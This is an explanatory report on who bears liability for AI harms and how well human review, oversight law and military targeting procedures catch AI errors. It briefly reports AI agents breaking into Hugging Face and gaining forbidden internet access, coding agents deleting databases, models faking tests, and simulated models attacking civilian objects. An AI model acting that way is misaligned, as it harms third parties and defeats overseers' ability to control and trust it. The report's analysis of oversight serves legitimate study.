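A hospital trust's duty of care is non-delegable, meaning the trust can't hand it to a supplier, so a patient may not need to show that the doctor or the hospital was careless. The patient would still generally have to show that somebody was, such as the company that built the diagnostic tool. If nobody was careless, the loss usually stays with the person who suffered it. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the statement.

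Strict liability is the main exception, but it is narrower in England than in the EU. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to AI inside a physical product but probably not to software alone, and the Law Commission plans to consider whether to extend it. The heater controller is a physical product, but its fault arrived in an update, and the Act gives a manufacturer a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. The scalded woman would then have to prove negligence. The update may help her do so, because the drafters think that supplying updates can support a duty of care, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. She could also argue that a careful company would have tested the code with a disconnected sensor.

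### What California's AB 316 takes away

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that the claimant blames for a harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law therefore covers everyone from the model's developer to a company that only used the tool.

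But it doesn't make any of them liable, because the claimant still has to establish negligence, a defective product or some other legal wrong. The law also expressly preserves every other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and whether someone else was partly at fault. The legislature clarified these exceptions in September 2025, shortly before it passed the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded opposition from TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted.

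Defendants have the most room to argue about foreseeability. A company can't argue that it owes nothing because the agent acted alone, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent's actions. The two arguments will often rest on the same facts. In the cases over the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI may still argue that it couldn't have foreseen what the agent did, but its staff had seen agents gain forbidden internet access weeks earlier, which makes surprise harder to claim.

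AB 316 may also increase the pressure on reviewers, because a defendant that can't blame the AI can still blame another person, most obviously the one who approved the output. Blaming the reviewer helps a defendant less if it employs the reviewer, since an employer is liable for an employee's negligence. A tool vendor has more to gain, because it can argue that its customer's reviewer should have caught the error. California law generally makes each careless party pay only its own share of a victim's pain and suffering, although the victim can collect all her medical bills and lost wages from any one of them.

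California courts have held manufacturers strictly liable for defective goods since 1963, so the scalded woman would have a strong claim over the heater controller. It is less clear how that rule applies to a later update. The table compares her position with the guesthouse's under the three systems.

| Where | Her claim against the controller company | Her claim against the coding agent's vendor or the model developer | The guesthouse's €20,000 |
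|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Strict liability, including for the update | Uncertain; she must show that the agent or model was itself defective | Nothing under the directive; some national laws may allow a negligence claim |
| England | Negligence, because the fault arrived after the sale | Negligence; unlikely to succeed against the model developer | Recoverable only through a contract, as a rule |
| California | Strict liability for the device, perhaps only negligence for the update | Negligence or product liability; "the AI did it" is no defence, but "nobody could have foreseen it" may be | Recoverable only through a contract, as a rule |

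The guesthouse's contracts are unlikely to help. The wholesaler delivered a controller that worked, and a seller is generally responsible for the condition of goods at delivery. The controller company probably made the guesthouse accept software terms that exclude liability for lost profits. Unless a court strikes out those terms, the guesthouse bears the €20,000 loss itself, even though the same line of code caused both losses.

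### What Congress is considering

No US federal statute settles who pays when an AI system causes harm. The most ambitious current proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would make model developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The attack on Hugging Face closely fits that description, since Hugging Face was a third party and OpenAI says no human directed its models there. It is harder to predict how the draft would apply to the heater. The coding agent wrote the faulty line, but a reviewer approved it and a company shipped it, so a court might not regard the scald as the model's action. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and it would leave stronger state laws in place.

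Earlier proposals disagree about whom to protect. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private claimants and attorneys general sue developers over defective design or failure to warn, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would impose a duty of care on both developers and deploying organisations, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would instead shield developers from liability if they published information about how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The shield would apply when professionals such as doctors use the AI in their work, and those professionals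 would be responsible for errors they failed to catch.

### Should model developers pay?

The model developer is the party least likely to pay for the scald in all three systems. To change that, the Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted two bills for American states to adopt. One would treat the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable models) as its manufacturer, unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. The other would make these developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or "absence of human control", so a developer couldn't defend itself by showing that a person had approved the model's output. Both bills would invalidate contracts that shift the developer's liability to its customers.

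One argument for developer liability is that a developer can correct a dangerous tendency for every customer at once, while the customers often can't detect it. In Anthropic's simulations of its own break-ins, newer models did severe harm much less often, which is some evidence that such corrections are possible. Van Sparrentak argues from fairness. She told the Parliament that if a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages", and she sees no reason to treat AI differently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

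But unlike a charger, which has one purpose, a general-purpose model has thousands. Its developer has never heard of the heater controller and can't test the code with a disconnected sensor, which the controller company can do in an afternoon. OpenAI's tests of its own models also showed how much the risk depends on the set-up in which a model runs. If the developer paid for every failure, it would have to raise its prices for everyone, so careful customers would subsidise careless ones, who would have less reason to improve.

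The usual answer is to separate what the victim receives from what each company finally pays. The institute's product liability bill would let a victim recover full damages from any liable company in the chain, and the companies would then split the cost according to what each contributed. The EU directive does much the same among manufacturers. This protects the scalded woman without excusing the controller company, which would probably bear most of the cost because it skipped an easy test. But splitting the cost requires expensive second lawsuits, which a small company may lose to a vendor with better lawyers and a contract clause capping its liability. The institute's ban on such clauses would matter a great deal in those disputes.

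Kokalari argues more broadly that Europe needs less regulation, and liability does discourage companies from releasing products. Whether that is bad depends on the product. Strict liability is also less effective at deterring the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Unless the law also requires insurance, a developer facing a small chance of a loss far beyond its assets has little financial reason to prevent the part it couldn't pay.

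The argument for developer liability is strongest where a model acts by itself against someone who never agreed to use it. Hugging Face couldn't negotiate terms with OpenAI, inspect its tests or switch off its agents. The argument is weaker in the heater case, where a company chose the tool, wrote the instructions and had a person check the code before release. The share of the damages that company should pay, and how much it can fairly blame its reviewer, depend on whether a careful reader would have noticed the missing sensor reading.

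## Does human review catch AI errors?

The reviewer at the heater company could have caught the fault by asking what the code does when the sensor sends nothing. Researchers have begun to measure how well people check an AI system's work. The evidence is patchy, but it suggests that reviewers catch some errors, that they look less closely as the amount of work to review grows, and that how well they review depends on conditions other people set.

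### What a reviewer needs

An approval is meaningful only if the reviewer could have found an error and could have refused. The reviewer needs information from outside the system under review, time to use it, the competence to understand it, the authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. The online shop's reviewer had perhaps two of these. He understood databases, and the shop's rules let him reject the deletion script. But the summary he relied on came from the agent, and reviewing thirty-one changes in a five-hour afternoon left him less than ten minutes for each. If his managers also track how quickly changes ship, a reviewer who keeps rejecting them will seem to be the cause of delays.

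Human review can fail when one condition is missing, even if the others are met. Without a recent photograph, the air force commander could have spent a whole day on the clinic's file and still read that the building was an arms depot.

AI tools often ask for approval without giving users the information they need to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A user who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, authorises whatever that script contains. A prompt stating how many paid orders were about to be lost would have helped the shop's reviewer far more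 than the script itself.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. Article 26 requires organisations that deploy these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

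The Act therefore covers competence and the authority to refuse. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that Article 14 is vague about how deeply an overseer must understand the system. Neither article mentions time, unless "support" includes it, and neither protects an overseer who stops a system that a manager wanted running. Article 14 comes close to requiring independent information only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work, but both may be relying on the same blurred photograph.

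Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It won't cover the shop's script, because writing ordinary business software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It won't cover the air force's target list either, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Article 14 is still useful as a checklist, and it places its duties on organisations rather than on the person operating the system.

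### Do engineers notice faults in AI-written code?

Experiments give little sign that reviewers go easy on code because an AI wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 participants reviewed code that was either labelled as AI-written or left unlabelled. They gave the labelled code the same scrutiny but spent longer on it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), each participant rated four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the page described the author as a beginner or a senior engineer, and whether it said the author had used AI. The AI label did not bias the ratings, but the author's supposed rank did, which is a little worrying because the rank was fictitious and unrelated to the bugs.

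People can check code carefully and still miss its faults. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes 44 professional engineers who wrote security-related code with and without GitHub Copilot. They knew that the researchers would judge the code's security. Nobody produced a fully secure solution, with or without AI, and many didn't realise that their finished code was insecure. These engineers were checking their own work, which is harder in some ways than checking a colleague's. But a reviewer who doesn't know what secure code looks like won't find the flaws in a colleague's code either, however long they spend on it.

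People also tend to stop checking once a program appears to work. Participants in the preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) often relied on visible results to decide whether to look further. The heater code would have passed a check of its visible results, because it worked until a sensor reading went missing.

Published detection rates for everyday review of AI-written changes are scarce. The most quoted figure for review in general dates from 1976. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) recounts that Michael Fagan of IBM reported that year that formal inspections found up to 80 percent of errors before testing. Those inspections involved trained moderators, written checklists and face-to-face meetings, and no code could pass until someone had verified the corrections. Skimming a pull request is much less thorough, so 80 percent is better read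 as a ceiling for everyday review than as an estimate.

### What happens when the volume grows

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 engineers there through 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90 percent of its pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had twice as many.

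The company coped partly by having people review more pull requests, but mostly by moving review to automated tools. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading and to have approved most of the extra work with little scrutiny.

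Surprisingly, there was no obvious harm. Engineers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and an AI-written change was no more likely to lead to a quick bug fix. Perhaps human reviewers would have caught little in the changes they no longer read, or perhaps automated checks caught the same problems. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss defects that surface slowly. The heater fault, for example, would not have shown up until the next power cut. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI tools and many new projects.

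Individual reviewers also become more likely to approve AI-written code with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 repeat reviewers on GitHub. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of the time in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the latest tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over the same period, so growing leniency alone doesn't explain the increase.

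Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer who had only learned that the agents were reliable would approve more but inspect just as closely. But better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, and they did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved. Only an experiment using code with known faults could distinguish the two explanations.

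*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 33,596 agent-written changes to GitHub's more popular projects, 61 percent received no review, 23 percent received only an AI review, and about 16 percent were reviewed by a person. In projects that received both agent-written and human-written changes, a person reviewed about 30 percent of the agent-written ones and 31 percent of the human-written ones, which suggests that AI code is not neglected in particular. About a quarter of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2 percent on human-written changes.

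AI reviewers can fill some of the gap. They don't get tired, but engineers find much of their advice unhelpful. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that engineers adopted 16.6 percent of suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5 percent from human reviewers. According to Kamalı and colleagues, people who review with AI assistance find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. An engineer surveyed for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) feared that "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it".

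The same survey, of 100 engineers at five companies, found that they typically spent about three hours a week on review, enough for twelve changes at fifteen minutes each. Sonar, which sells software that checks code, surveyed more than 1,100 engineers for a report published in January 2026. Of these, 96 percent did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before saving it to a project. Sonar profits from distrust of AI-written code, and people may not describe their own habits accurately, but the engineers had little to gain by admitting that they skip checks.

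Model developers face the same problem. Bodkin and colleagues found that, in leading open-source AI projects, human review comments per line of code fell as output rose. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### Following a machine's advice about a target

Security decisions differ from code review because the machine usually offers a judgment, such as "enemy aircraft", rather than a product that someone can test. In the largest experiment on such advice, Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; journal version 2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from what they believed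 was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Those with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of switching after the AI's advice, compared with 25 percent for those with a modest background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are modest, and switching measures reliance on AI, not necessarily error, because some of the advice was correct.

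*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) later gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared their errors with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The comparison used only rounds in which the picture showed enough to settle the answer. Across all these trials, whether the AI advice was right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent and the public in 9 percent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it, from a statistical model, was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

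Both groups rejected correct AI advice much more often than they accepted incorrect advice, doing so in about 45 percent of trials. Some of these rejections may reflect people's confidence in their first answer rather than distrust of machines, but the experiment couldn't distinguish the two. A person who overrules the system isn't necessarily showing better judgment, so anyone investigating a mistaken strike would have to ask about the warnings people ignored as well as the recommendations they followed.

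Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, but their experiment can't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task than the public, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right against 52 percent, although the statistical model adjusted for this. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They were students working for a small course bonus, with no commander waiting for an answer and no lives at stake. The experiment also didn't test cases where a system fails to raise an alarm and so the person never looks. Armed forces have procedures meant to guard against some of these failures, but a laboratory task with the correct answer visible on the screen is close to the easiest case for human review.

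### How many errors get through

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 code changes or proposed targets, and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of errors finds 14 and misses 6. These figures are hypothetical.

A second reviewer who also catches 70 percent of errors, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, finds on average 4.2 of the 6 errors the first missed, leaving 1.8. But independence is a strong assumption. If both reviewers consult the same faulty record, the second may miss exactly what the first missed, and all 6 errors pass. The second signature then makes the decision look safer without catching any more errors. A second reader of the clinic's file, for example, would have found the same information in it as the first.

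Reviewers also have little time for each item. Ten reviewers working for 24 hours without a break have 14,400 minutes in total, or 14.4 minutes for each of the 1,000 items. If two people have to read every item, each has 7.2 minutes to read it.

| Arrangement, with ten reviewers for 24 hours | Errors that pass | Minutes per reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one reviewer each | 6 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 items, two independent reviewers each | 1.8 | 7.2 |
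| 1,000 items, two reviewers relying on the same faulty record | Up to 6 | 7.2 |
| 3,000 items at the same error rate, one reviewer each | 18 | 4.8 |

The table makes the busier arrangements look better than they are, because its figures are based on people catching 70 percent of errors however little time they have. The figures are also based on reviewers working 24 hours a day. With eight-hour shifts, every figure in the last column would fall by two-thirds, and the reviewers of 3,000 items would have 96 seconds for each.

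Reviewers also reject correct items. If they wrongly reject 5 percent of the 980 correct items, they reject 49 along with the 14 real errors. Nearly four out of five rejections are then mistaken, and an impatient manager could easily conclude that the reviewers are too fussy. So protection from penalties matters even for reviewers who do the job well.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 such policies with the research on how people use automated advice and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. The policies then make it acceptable to adopt a flawed system, because a human will supposedly catch its errors. They also let the agency and its vendor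 blame that human when errors get through, which builds a moral crumple zone into the rules.

Software contracts fit his description rather well. They make users responsible for checking the output, but Farrag and Saber found no record that anyone does. The vendor loses nothing if the customer never reads the code, and the clause helps the vendor in court.

Imperfect review still prevents harm. In the example above, one fallible reviewer catches 14 of 20 errors, sparing the people those errors would have affected. Reviewers' performance also depends on conditions that an organisation can change. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, so placing some blame on reviewers may be useful. A legal duty to provide effective oversight also gives victims grounds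 to challenge an organisation whose reviewers signed off without checking.

Green could accept much of this, because he doesn't propose to remove people from decisions. He would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public could then scrutinise that justification. The disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Under most current rules, an organisation can assume that its reviewers are effective until something goes wrong, and then ask why a reviewer failed. Requiring the evidence first, as Green proposes, is better because an organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch, while a reviewer with ten minutes for each change can't do much to catch more.

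His objection is weaker where a reviewer can check the AI's output quickly and independently. An engineer who can run the heater code with the sensor unplugged provides real oversight, while an analyst who sees only a score and the record behind it might provide only the appearance of it.

### What works better than asking people to be careful

Automated tests repeat the same check on every change, however many there are in an afternoon. A test that disconnects the sensor would catch the heater fault every time. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which projects discovered more problems after they began to build and test each change automatically. They also report that Google's engineers fixed more than 1,000 issues after the company added a bug-finding program to its review process. However, tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and Bodkin and colleagues note that AI models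 sometimes fake them. An organisation therefore needs some tests that the agent can't edit.

Staged release limits the damage from errors that tests miss. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1 percent of the computers and waited, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of more than 8 million. The company introduced staged releases for such updates afterwards. Some actions can't be staged, such as an airstrike on a building that might be a clinic. The shop couldn't stage its script either, because it had only one live database, but it could have run the script on a copy first and kept a backup.

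Restricted permissions work even if the reviewer isn't paying attention, and tighter ones could have prevented the failures at Amazon and Replit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how engineers work with coding agents, recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some. Reviewers would then also have fewer prompts to read. The study found that only 20 percent of engineers logged or audited what their agents did, so most would struggle to reconstruct a failure.

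Seeded errors are faults that an organisation plants to test whether reviewers find them, then removes before they can do harm. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. The case for the practice rests on the finding that people miss things more often when they are rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. In a follow-up, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback improved detection. Searching a picture differs from reading code, and nobody has shown that planted bugs make code reviewers better, but they would at least produce a detection rate, which the studies of AI-written code lack.

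Bodkin and colleagues also propose testing whether people understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, the work would stop. This is still a proposal and would be expensive, but it would expose approvals that nobody could defend.

Tests, staged release and permissions all move responsibility from the reviewer to the organisation, because a reviewer seldom has the power to introduce them. Seeded errors can also make the organisation more responsible, because they show it how well review works, although they seem to shift responsibility to the reviewer who misses them. An organisation that knows its reviewers miss half the seeded errors, and still gives them thirty-one changes an afternoon, can hardly claim that it didn't foresee the next deleted database.

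## How is human approval of AI-assisted strikes supposed to work?

In the invented clinic strike, only an analyst and a commander could have caught the outdated record before the bombing. Real US procedure involves many more people. A planned target goes through a six-phase process called the joint targeting cycle, in which intelligence analysts, targeting officers and lawyers should all check it before a commander approves it.

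### The six phases of the joint targeting cycle

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* lists the six phases. The table follows the clinic, which the air force still believes is an arms depot, through each phase. The last column names who would have to explain a mistake made in that phase.

| Phase | What happens to the "depot" | What software can do | Who has to explain a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
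| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander decides to attack the enemy's arms supply | Summarise intelligence | The commander |
| 2. Target development and prioritisation | An analyst nominates the building, others verify it, a lawyer reviews it, and it joins a ranked list | Find, describe and rank buildings | The analyst, the targeting officer who verified it and the lawyer |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners choose a weapon and estimate civilian deaths | Suggest weapons and model the blast | The planners |
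| 4. Decision and force assignment | The commander approves the strike and assigns a unit | Suggest which unit should attack | The commander |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | A crew plans the flight, looks for anything unexpected and attacks | Plan routes and pass on new information | The mission commander and the crew |
| 6. Combat assessment | Analysts study the damage and may recommend a second strike | Read damage reports and draft a new list | The analysts, and the commander if a second strike follows |

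The second phase matters most for the clinic. After the analyst nominates the building, other staff are supposed to check whether the intelligence is accurate and whether the building is a lawful target. US doctrine requires current data and intelligence from all available sources, so a targeting officer may not accept a label just because it is in a database. Targeting officers, military lawyers and the approving commander share the duty to verify the label, so the intelligence agency that supplied it isn't solely responsible for it.

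Lawyers review targets at every level of command, but if a file wrongly describes a building as an arms depot, the lawyer will correctly advise that, on those facts, it is a lawful target. Just Security makes this point about the strike on the school in Minab, which old intelligence still labelled as part of a naval base. An early error can also reduce scrutiny later. Planners expect few civilians in a depot, so they estimate few civilian deaths, and a low estimate generally lets a less senior commander approve the strike.

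The full cycle suits targets that don't move. If a target may move, staff compress the middle phases into minutes. In a hypothetical scenario on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, an officer has 90 seconds to decide on a target that an ally's AI has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The legal adviser gets 30 of those seconds. An allied intelligence team spent 16 hours building the file, but the officer has never met them and can do little more than ask them a question over the radio.

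Decision-support software can be used in almost any phase. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) distinguishes tools that only combine and display information from tools that suggest courses of action. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the US military's Maven system does both and can draft a new target list after each attack. In phase four, a commander may therefore approve an option that the same software put together in phases two and three.

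Drinkall also ran 90 simulated crises in which three language models, all now outdated, chose the actions themselves. Each model attacked civilian objects in some simulations. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9. No human reviewed these choices, so the figures don't predict what would happen in a real headquarters, but they suggest that the choice of model affects which options a commander sees.

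### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the best-known American rule on human judgment in war. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Autonomous weapons, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, while semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected.

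Most of the policy's detail concerns design and testing. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request input from the operator. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch its functions off. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. People who authorise or operate a weapon must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war. The policy doesn't list what they have to check before a particular strike.

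It doesn't require a human in the loop either, although people commonly think it does. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) treats this belief as a myth. In a paper for UN talks in 2018, the US government explained that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and the task, and need not mean manual control. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a ship under missile attack doesn't have time for six phases of staff work. But that flexibility also makes it hard to show afterwards that anyone exercised too little judgment.

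The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it may not cover a program that only recommends targets and doesn't fire anything. It does cover a weapon with built-in software that points out possible targets to its operator, which it classes as a semi-autonomous weapon. But it probably doesn't cover the same software running separately on a planner's computer, even though the software may influence far more strikes there.

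The law of war governs every strike, including AI-assisted ones, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI hold its personnel responsible for how they use the technology. CNN reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no other explicit limits on where AI can be used in the steps leading to a strike.

### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The order aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The requirements described here are from the 2023 version, which the update was meant to change.

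Some members of Congress want to widen the directive instead. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend it beyond weapons to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including those that develop targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

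The Senate committee's version would require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks unless people exercise appropriate judgment. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the text doesn't explain what that judgment would look like. Putting the old phrase in a statute would make it harder for a president to remove, but it wouldn't make it easier to decide whether a commander who spent three minutes on a file had exercised appropriate judgment.

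The Pentagon had already revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026, without publishing it. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the new text mentions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns against relying too much on AI output. If this second-hand account of a secret document is accurate, some people who now approve actions will only supervise them, which armed forces call having a human on the loop. A supervisor who does not intervene leaves no record of approval, so an investigator would have to establish what the supervisor saw and whether there was time to stop the attack.

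### Australia's accountable officers

The American directive mostly describes what a weapon must allow people to do. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) puts more emphasis on who is accountable. It relies on a named accountable officer, who can't transfer that accountability to a technology. According to the department's official summary, *Artificial intelligence*, the aim is to "preserve individual accountability for AI-enabled decisions and outcomes". The policy isn't limited to weapons, so it matters less whether a targeting program counts as one.

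Naming someone in advance helps with the problem of many hands, because nobody can later claim that the job belonged to someone else. But it doesn't give that person the means to do the job. The Cove notes that published Australian doctrine has yet to define the standard for a commander who receives an AI recommendation. In practice, Australians who serve with allies follow whatever standard the ally has built into its targeting tool. An officer who has 90 seconds to decide using another country's software could become a moral crumple zone, someone the policy has chosen in advance to take the blame for failures they had little control over.

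### Meaningful human control and the UN talks

Many governments and campaigners prefer a stricter phrase, "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Its supporters generally mean that a person must understand what a weapon will do, be able to stop it and answer for the result. Forty-two states backed the phrase in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove. Australia did not join them. Britain uses the phrase in some documents, but its military AI rules require "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles call for "clear human responsibility". DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control.

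The word "meaningful" sets a minimum, though it is no more precise than "appropriate". An officer who approves a target without any way to question it may have exercised the level of judgment a superior considered appropriate, but it would be much harder to argue that the officer had meaningful control.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, object that the phrase presumes simple machines and commanders who manage every detail. They propose that commanders treat advanced systems more like subordinates, setting an aim and limits on risk but leaving the execution to the system. Armies have worked this way with people for more than a century. But a machine that exceeds its orders can't be court-martialled as a lieutenant can, so the commander would have to answer for the machine's part too.

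Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its expert group has moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise between the two camps. Wondrasek reported in September 2026 that the talks had produced no binding treaty. The convention's review conference followed in November. These conferences decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. A new protocol would bind only the states that later accepted it. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so even if they produced a treaty, it might not cover the software that recommended the clinic as a target.

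### Twenty seconds for a Lavender target

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people at one point. If these figures are right, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

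Checking that a target is a man would catch very few of those mistakes. According to the sources, the system typically erred by marking someone with little or no connection to a militant group, and most such people in its data could well have been men. To find that error, an officer would have had to look at why the system had marked the person.

The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It called the reported figures "baseless in fact" and said that its systems help human analysts and don't replace them. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since officers under pressure can ignore a directive.

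Later reporting supports Abraham's description of looser rules. In December 2024 The New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike. The report doesn't establish how long anyone spent on a Lavender target. The Cove argues that the exact numbers matter less than the procedure, which was either too weak for the pace of the strikes or too poorly documented for an outsider to verify. Records of what each officer opened, and for how long, would settle much of the dispute, but the Israeli military controls them.

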